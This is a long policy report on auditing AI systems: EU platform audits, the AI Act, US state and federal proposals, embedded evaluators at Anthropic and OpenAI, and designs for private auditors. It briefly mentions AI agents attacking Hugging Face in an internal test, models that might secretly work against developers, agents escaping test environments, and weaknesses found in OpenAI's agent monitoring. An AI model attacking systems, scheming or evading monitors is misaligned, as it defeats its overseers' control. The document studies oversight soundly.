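With a subpoena, the department could answer the question that the Cornell students could not, by asking an employer how it weighs the score and comparing the reply with what its managers do. But Levine has also had to deal with hidden fees, personalized prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, each of which bothers far more voters than impact ratios do.

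### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as very large and publishes a list of them. Article 37 requires each one to have an audit every year. They must also give researchers data. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as handling complaints, labelling advertisements, and assessing and reducing systemic risks.

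Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, and most have hired one of the big four accounting firms. The Act tries to limit the conflict of interest. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after it, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules resemble the ones for American financial auditors. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so these auditors are second parties under the stricter definition in *Addressing the regulatory gap*. The paper cites scholars who worry about "audit capture", in which a large platform uses its market power to influence the firms that audit it.

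For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Most of the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, therefore had a negative overall opinion, although the auditors usually found that the platform met the large majority of its duties. Paid auditors can evidently tell a client that it has broken the law. But the overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a platform that missed a minor reporting deadline gets the same opinion as one that failed to protect children.

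A negative opinion carries no penalty. The platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't, and sends the audit report and its response to the Commission and the national regulator. The Commission can use these as evidence or as a reason to ask more questions. So far it has relied mainly on its own investigations. It opened its case against X in December 2023, before the first audits, and that case led to the €120 million fine two years later. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the public got no independent view on some of the most serious questions until the Commission had finished.

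Critics also find the audits shallow where they most need to be thorough. Auditors can check fairly easily whether a platform has a complaints button, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform has reduced the risk its recommendations pose to teenagers, because nobody has agreed how to measure that risk or how much reduction is enough. Auditors have often accepted the platform's own benchmark and then checked whether the company had carried out and documented a risk assessment, which doesn't show whether the assessment was right. The Act's separate route for researchers to obtain platform data should eventually let someone test the assessments themselves.

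OpenAI will also face these audits, now that ChatGPT is on the Commission's list. If ChatGPT's designation does not cover ordinary conversations, the auditors will not have to examine them.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not require outside checks for most of the uses it lists as high-risk. Hiring software is one example. Its vendor must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and write technical documentation. The vendor then checks its own work, signs a declaration that the product complies, and puts the CE mark on it. No outsider has to examine the software before an employer can use it. The same is true of software that scores borrowers or marks exams.

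An accredited outside organization, called a notified body, checks AI systems in two situations. The first involves software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. A company selling it can assess itself only if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise, a notified body must examine its documents and quality controls. The second involves AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. If a notified body has to approve the product, it also checks the AI.

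Manufacturers choose and pay notified bodies, and this oversight can fail. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality controls on the basis of announced visits. Accreditation had shown that the inspectors were competent to examine such a factory, but it did not ensure that they would open an implant to check the filling.

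*Addressing the regulatory gap*, written before the Act took effect, cites the argument that self-assessment and a company's own monitoring after sale don't provide sufficient oversight. The strongest defence of self-assessment is that thousands of products fall into the high-risk category and there are far too few qualified auditors to examine them all. National authorities can still inspect a product later and demand its documents, so a company that signs a false declaration takes a risk. The size of that risk depends on how many inspectors the authorities employ.

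In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of these duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission's AI Office | Duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Hiring, credit, exams and similar uses | The developer itself | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
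| Identifying people from physical features | The developer or a notified body | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | A notified body, if the product already needs one | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are therefore the Act's most important outside check in force. The Commission can demand documents from companies. If the documents don't settle whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through an interface or to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British and American testing institutes have none of these powers. But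 the Commission has had them for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

### When the code of practice requires an outside evaluator

To help companies comply, the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its chapter on the most serious risks (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests.

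The commitment has two exceptions. A company does not need an outside evaluator if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It also does not need one if it searched early enough, including through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

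The first exception keeps evaluators from spending their time on minor updates, and the second keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release. But the company itself decides whether it qualifies for either. A developer that offers a low fee, a short test and strict limits on publication might find that no good evaluator applies, and the code would then allow it to go ahead without an outside evaluator. The AI Office could prevent this by asking to see the terms on offer and the names of those who turned the work down.

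A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did. It then has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. The Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them but doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

### Three state laws on frontier models

American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

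California's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required them from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also included yearly outside audits, but the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 does not require them.

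Illinois kept a requirement that frontier developers have an independent audit every year in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also covers what auditors can see, how long records must be stored and what the developer has to publish. It is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier models, and it may have national effects, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois.

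| | Yearly outside audit | What happened to the audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | A draft required it from 2030, and legislators took it out |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | An early draft required it, and the final law does not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | It survived |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the case for California's lighter approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid this by having companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The evidence can later support better rules. Since finishing the report, contributors have taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives developers'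 incident reports. This is another sign of how small the field is, though it doesn't discredit the report.

California's "trust but verify" approach is weak on verification. If a developer there publishes a plan to test its models for biological risks and a report that the tests went well, no auditor has to confirm that the tests took place. The state can sue the developer for a false statement, but someone first has to discover that it was false. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. In 2026 the state passed two more laws, on standards for private verifiers and a public register of AI auditors. These laws prepare for outside audits but do not require any frontier developer to have one.

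Only those on the register may offer or conduct an AI audit. Depending on how officials interpret "audit", this rule could exclude academics who test systems uninvited, such as Buolamwini and Gebru, as well as incompetent firms.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires an outside audit of a frontier model. The most prominent bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed parts of it at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

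OpenAI's support for "parts" of a bill means it can still oppose the parts that would give an audit serious consequences for the company. Hiring a required auditor costs a large company little. The provisions worth watching are those that determine who selects the auditor, whether the developer can edit the report, and what happens after a bad result.

A separate draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which its sponsors circulated for discussion, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. California's proposed Assure Act also imposes no obligations unless it becomes law.

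### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent part of each company's board (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

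The accord has no legal force, as Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* explains, so a company can break its promise to hire an auditor without breaking the law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

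The accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications, independence test or conflict-of-interest rules, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might invite a skilled evaluator to examine everything, while the other hires the firm that designed its safety controls to check a few of them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from tighter definitions, but the point is right. The arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture shows that it will matter soon.

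The accord is at least public, unlike the framework for voluntary tests that the White House settled in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September, the campaign group ARI and its allies wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). While it remains private, outsiders can't tell whether companies have kept their promises under it.

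A voluntary promise can unintentionally gain some legal force. If a company falsely advertises that independent auditors have approved its chatbot, a state may be able to sue it for deceiving consumers.

### Courts arrive late but can compel evidence

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI; Florida had sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

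No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If judges reject OpenAI's first attempts to have the cases dismissed, the cases will move to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The states could ask for OpenAI's internal safety tests, its staff's messages about the risks to children, its complaint records and the history of changes to ChatGPT. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it if it doesn't.

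A state suing over suicides has an obvious reason to request the data behind OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and a judge could order the company to provide it. No voluntary auditor has a comparable power to obtain data.

Courts have made companies disclose evidence that researchers could not get. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant rejected for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software helps employers sort candidates. In 2025 the judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, and ordered Workday to list the customers who had switched on certain AI features. The Cornell students needed this sort of list and couldn't get it. The case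 also shows a gap in Local Law 144, whose audits cover sex and race but not age.

Still, litigation is a poor substitute for an audit. It starts after someone has been harmed, knows it, and can find a lawyer. It takes years, and by the time a court has examined a chatbot, the company may have replaced it several times. Judges often let only the lawyers and their experts see confidential documents, and most cases end in a settlement, which may keep those documents secret permanently. State attorneys general can insist on disclosure when they settle. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry opened millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and researchers still use them.

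The threat of legal discovery can also discourage companies from looking for faults, since they can't be made to hand over results of tests they never ran. *Null Compliance* describes this "deliberate ignorance" as a familiar problem in regulation. A compulsory audit is the natural answer, because the company can no longer choose to remain unaware of its system's faults.

### Why a duty to audit can produce so little

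New York's experience suggests that a law's definition of who is covered matters more than its wording on what auditors must calculate. An employer could read the rules and privately decide it was exempt, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that was breaking the law. The city could fix this without changing the definition by requiring every large employer that uses software to rank or score applicants to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it doesn't need one. Anyone could then see that an employer that filed nothing was in violation, and the city could prove an offence if a statement was false.

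Companies have less room to argue that frontier AI laws don't cover them, because these laws use numerical thresholds. California's strictest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. But the computing threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to build a given capability with less computing.

Complaints can't drive enforcement of Local Law 144 if rejected applicants don't know that software scored them, and they seldom do. They also have no right to sue under the law. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints to the department at the time it was written. An agency that relies on complaints about hiring software will receive few, and may take that as a sign that employers are complying. It would learn more by picking 50 employers at random each year and asking for their records.

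Maximum penalties vary widely. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million for a violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The AI Act's 3 per cent would be $600 million, and the Digital Services Act's 6 per cent would be $1.2 billion. Large fines don't deter companies if regulators never impose them, but a regulator that can impose only small fines has little to threaten companies with. New York penalises employers for failing to publish an audit, but not for using a tool that failed one, so most of the legal risk comes from publishing a bad result. A fairer rule would give employers who publish one a limited time to fix the tool before anyone could use the audit against them.

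Finally, someone competent has to read the reports. When the city's staff and the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 times as many problems. New York keeps no central collection of audits, so officials have to look for them on employers' websites. Europe's platform audits go to a regulator that has technical staff and can impose large fines. That makes them the more promising model, even though they treat the hardest risks superficially.

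### Objections on cost and timing

Companies object that audits are expensive and that small firms will suffer most. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4 per cent of revenue from a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but 40 per cent from a start-up with $5 million. A rule that applied equally to both would protect the large company from competition. Desai makes a similar point and argues that requirements should match the risk. The frontier laws already do this by exempting smaller developers from their heaviest duties. This is harder for hiring software, where a small vendor's product may sort applicants for hundreds of employers. The vendor could pay for one thorough audit of the shared model, and each employer for a cheaper check of its own settings and results.

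The more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit the most capable models well. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which broadly favors outside assessment, says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law passed now might require tests that will be pointless in two years, and companies would still have to pay for them.

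A legislature can avoid much of this by putting only the lasting parts into the statute: who must have an audit, who may choose the auditor, what the auditor can see, who receives the report and what happens if the report is bad. None of these depends on the state of the science, and financial auditing settled most of them decades ago. The tests can go into standards that an agency updates every year. New York instead wrote a formula into its law and left the questions of scope and consequence largely to employers.

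Delay also does harm. Under the EU's amended timetable, a vendor can sell hiring software in Europe until December 2027 without meeting any of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and applicants the software wrongly rejects before then will not get those jobs later. An early audit law for frontier models would also give auditors experience. Illinois will soon need people who can do this work every year, and they will learn more from doing a few imperfect audits than from waiting for a perfect standard.

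## New designs for an auditing system

A legislature that requires audits must also choose who will carry them out. The main candidates are evaluators who work inside the developer, private auditors who work to graded levels of assurance, licensed verifiers who compete for clients, accredited certifiers on the European model, an industry-run standards body, and a public inspectorate. Four questions help compare them: who appoints and pays the auditor, what she can see, who checks her work, and what happens to the company if she finds something bad.

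### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic immediately committed to doing this and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge, and Microsoft's chief executive supported the idea (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*).

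An ordinary outside test takes place shortly before release, when the developer has already paid for the training and set a launch date. An embedded evaluator can raise problems during training and examine models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so tests of the products on sale might not have revealed the danger.

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, as well as Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades. They set five conditions:

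1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
2. Each developer brings in several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
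4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues if they reach one.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

Accenture's contract with Anthropic would fail the first condition, because the two companies do so much other business together. The exception for customers' data is reasonable, but under it even a fully embedded evaluator may not see the conversations in which a chatbot harms someone. The conditions also don't require a developer to act on a bad finding, so it could meet all five, publish a report that its model was dangerous, and still release the model.

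Several signatories work for organizations that would do the embedding. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members share donors and staff with each other and with the industry. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The conditions can be right despite these ties, but the ties make it more important that someone outside this circle decides whether a particular evaluator meets them.

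### What the first embedded teams could see and say

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

METR had been studying the speed of Anthropic's research since August, unpaid, as usual. Over eleven weeks, it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

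METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The open letter might not have prevented these redactions, since its signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property.

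METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This finding is useful because a company that misses its own early warning may start its precautions late. METR could publish the finding but had no power to make Anthropic respond.

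OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organizations, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
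- If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect it.

Claims like these give an auditor something definite to confirm or reject. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, but warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they have too little access or money, or if their findings barely affect the company's decisions.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip but makes whistleblowing harder. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI wouldn't confirm this, Apollo could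 report only that the company had declined to confirm something.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. The fourth organization is Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The objection is sound, because an employee who found something strange in one training run could look for it in another, while METR would have to ask.

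### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that American regulators station in large banks. Bak-Coleman thinks the idea comes from nuclear safety, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

| | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiners | Resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A non-profit | A public regulator | A public regulator |
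| Right to be there | Anthropic's invitation | Law | Law |
| Reports | Public, with redactions | Mostly confidential | Mostly public |
| Power behind them | Publicity | Fines and binding orders | Fines and orders to shut down |

A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and this decisive difference underlies Gyges's objection that METR lacks power. In a follow-up essay on AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators, Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't deal with the way hope of future access influences an evaluator's findings. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is evaluating. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose both the job and the next invitation if he wrote a critical report.

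Legal power doesn't prevent capture either. About 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's review of its own work concluded that supervisors had seen weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

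Nuclear oversight has failed in a similar way. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the plant. Its inspector general later found that the agency had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to save the owner money.

These cases show that inspectors can give a company too much benefit of the doubt even when they have an office in its building, a public salary and legal authority. They can't show whether embedding inspectors does more good than harm, because failures attract investigations, while an accident that an inspector prevents may leave no public trace.

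Regulators try to keep inspectors independent of the companies they inspect by rotating them between sites, and American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the job before they can work for a bank they supervised. AI evaluators could copy both rules. They could also split the work between one team that collects evidence inside the company and another that writes the conclusion and has never met the company's staff. The second team would need to see the unredacted evidence, so more people would have access to the company's secrets.

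Giving outside evaluators access to developers' secrets creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who hold the secrets of several developers will attract more capable thieves. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a single break-in at METR could expose both.

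Even so, deep access seems worth the risk of capture when the alternative is a week with a finished model. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found new weaknesses, which no outsider could have done through a chat window. The stronger remedy for capture is to remove the company's control over inviting auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for new legislation. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing, but it will lapse unless the House agrees by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

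### Audits graded by how much they can prove

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for private auditing. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by outsiders who have deep and secure access to a developer's non-public information. These auditors would verify the developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover general-purpose AI systems no more than a year behind the best ones. Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

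Under the new designs, auditors would examine the whole company. A model may pass every test and still be dangerous if thieves can copy it, or if managers overrule the safety team. Auditors would therefore read the company's records of who decided what and interview the people involved, as well as test the model.

Audits differ in how much they can prove, so the plan grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Suppose a developer claims that none of its agents has left a test environment this year.

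| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What an auditor might do about the claim | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of a particular system, and information the company provides | Test the agent and read the company's list of incidents | Now, for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Search logs for incidents missing from the list, and interview the engineers | Soon, for the leading developers |
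| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller range of systems, practices and risks | Look for unrecorded escapes across all the company's systems | Pilots once methods are ready |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Also establish that nobody hid a system or falsified the logs | After the first AAL-3 pilots |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best practice at the time. METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because it used interviews and confidential data from across the company. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was weaker in one important respect, because its investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

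AAL-4 is difficult to achieve because an auditor would need an account of all the company's computing power, with independent evidence of where the chips are and what they are doing. A chain of hashes can reveal that someone altered a log after writing it, and secure hardware can identify which model a machine is running, but neither can show that the company has no other machines. Under the plan, governments, donors and companies would therefore fund research before anyone attempts these audits. The plan orders the steps but sets no dates, which is a weakness because models are improving so quickly.

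Under this plan the developer would normally still hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want to limit the conflict of interest by making auditors disclose financial relationships, standardizing the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and requiring cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary.

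One proposal for checking the auditors is a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with government-approved standards. Like that board, it would give the public a measure of how poor the auditors' work is, though it would not guarantee good work.

Without a law, the pressure on a developer after a bad report would come mainly from its customers and insurers. The plan would strengthen this pressure by making audits a condition of government contracts. A hospital or defence ministry can refuse to buy an unaudited model. The pressure is weaker on a company that sells mostly to the public, and it does not address a dangerous model that the company keeps for internal use.

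### Licensed verifiers who compete for clients

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different use of private firms in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They thought governments lacked the skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but should not let companies set the goals.

Under this scheme, the government first decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve those results. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly.

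As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries. The state's 2026 law on private verifiers does not require developers to buy verification, which was central to the original idea. Rewarding certification with a legal defence is also risky, because it makes a certificate more valuable to a careless developer than to a careful one and leaves an injured user with less chance of compensation.

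Critics mainly object that companies will choose the most lenient verifier, and they usually cite credit ratings as an example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that soon failed.

Shopping around can work even if every verifier is honest. Suppose that five firms can test a faulty chatbot and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the developer hires one, the chatbot has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can try each in turn and keep the failures secret, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the chatbot is

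1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

A government could stop this trick by making developers register each audit before it begins and making verifiers report every result, including those from audits the developer cancels. It would then see four failures as well as one pass. It could also limit how often a developer can change verifiers. Assigning verifiers at random would work better, but it would remove most of the competition that the scheme relies on.

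Hadfield and Clark's own answer is that the government can punish lenient verifiers based on their results. This is convincing where failures are common enough to count. A verifier that passes biased hiring software, for example, will leave evidence in thousands of interview decisions. But rare disasters leave too little evidence to reliably identify a lax verifier. Suppose a strict verifier and a lax one have ten clients each, and each client's yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 per cent under the strict verifier and 3 per cent under the lax one. The lax verifier still has a 74 per cent chance of getting through a year without any accident, and a 22 per cent chance of getting through five.

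For catastrophic risks, the government would have to inspect how verifiers work instead of waiting for results. It would need many of the experts whose shortage led Hadfield and Clark to propose private regulators, though perhaps fewer than if the government did all the testing itself.

### Accredited gatekeepers

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a working paper by a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, proposes rules for AI auditors based on the EU's notified bodies, which are private inspectors with public accreditation.

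In legal theory, a gatekeeper is a private party that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate. If an auditor won't sign a company's accounts, the company can't easily sell shares. In theory, auditors will refuse when they should, because a reputation built with many clients is worth more to them than one client's fees. But concern for its reputation did not stop Enron's auditor from signing the company's accounts, and Langenbucher points out that some firms may even want a reputation for being accommodating.

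Some scholars would make gatekeepers pay for harm they fail to stop, even if they were not careless. Langenbucher argues that this remedy, designed for financial markets, would not suit AI. Financial auditors apply settled rules to accounts, while the laws and standards for AI are still changing. An auditor who had to pay for any harm a chatbot caused might refuse to audit chatbots, or charge so much that only the largest developers could afford an audit. But without some liability, a careless auditor may risk only the loss of a client.

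Langenbucher relies instead on checks before the audit starts. A public authority would accredit auditors and require them to be independent of their clients. The client would also set up a committee like the one that deals with a company's financial auditor, but with members who can translate between specialists. If an auditor reports that women get interviews at 0.79 times the rate men do, an engineer can say whether the model caused the gap, and a lawyer can say whether it breaks the law. A committee with only one of them might not understand the report.

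Auditors would publish their testing methods and standards in general terms but could keep their test questions secret. They would also publish a short certificate or score for each system they audit. An employer choosing hiring software could compare two certificates without reading 200 pages, and researchers could criticize the methods behind them.

Even a short certificate should state the version tested, the uses it covers, the margin of error and an expiry date. Researchers who wanted to challenge a single result would still need the evidence behind it.

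The notified-body model has a stronger penalty than embedded evaluation because, where the law requires a certificate, a manufacturer can't legally sell the product without one. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the inspector, as the French breast-implant maker did, and the AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems certify themselves. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them, but it hasn't been set up.

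Accreditation would also take time, and demand for audits may come before auditors are accredited. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). If every country accredits auditors separately, the few capable teams will spend much of their time applying for accreditation.

### A standards body run by the industry

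Developers could also inspect each other. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their rivals did, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

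The visitors know the work, and each company has a reason to care about safety at the others, because another accident could close plants everywhere. A company that ignored the institute would also still face the NRC, a public regulator that can shut its plant.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such support. American companies adopted it after a 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For years it had neither outside inspections nor penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined. Some companies may have used membership as a substitute for improvement.

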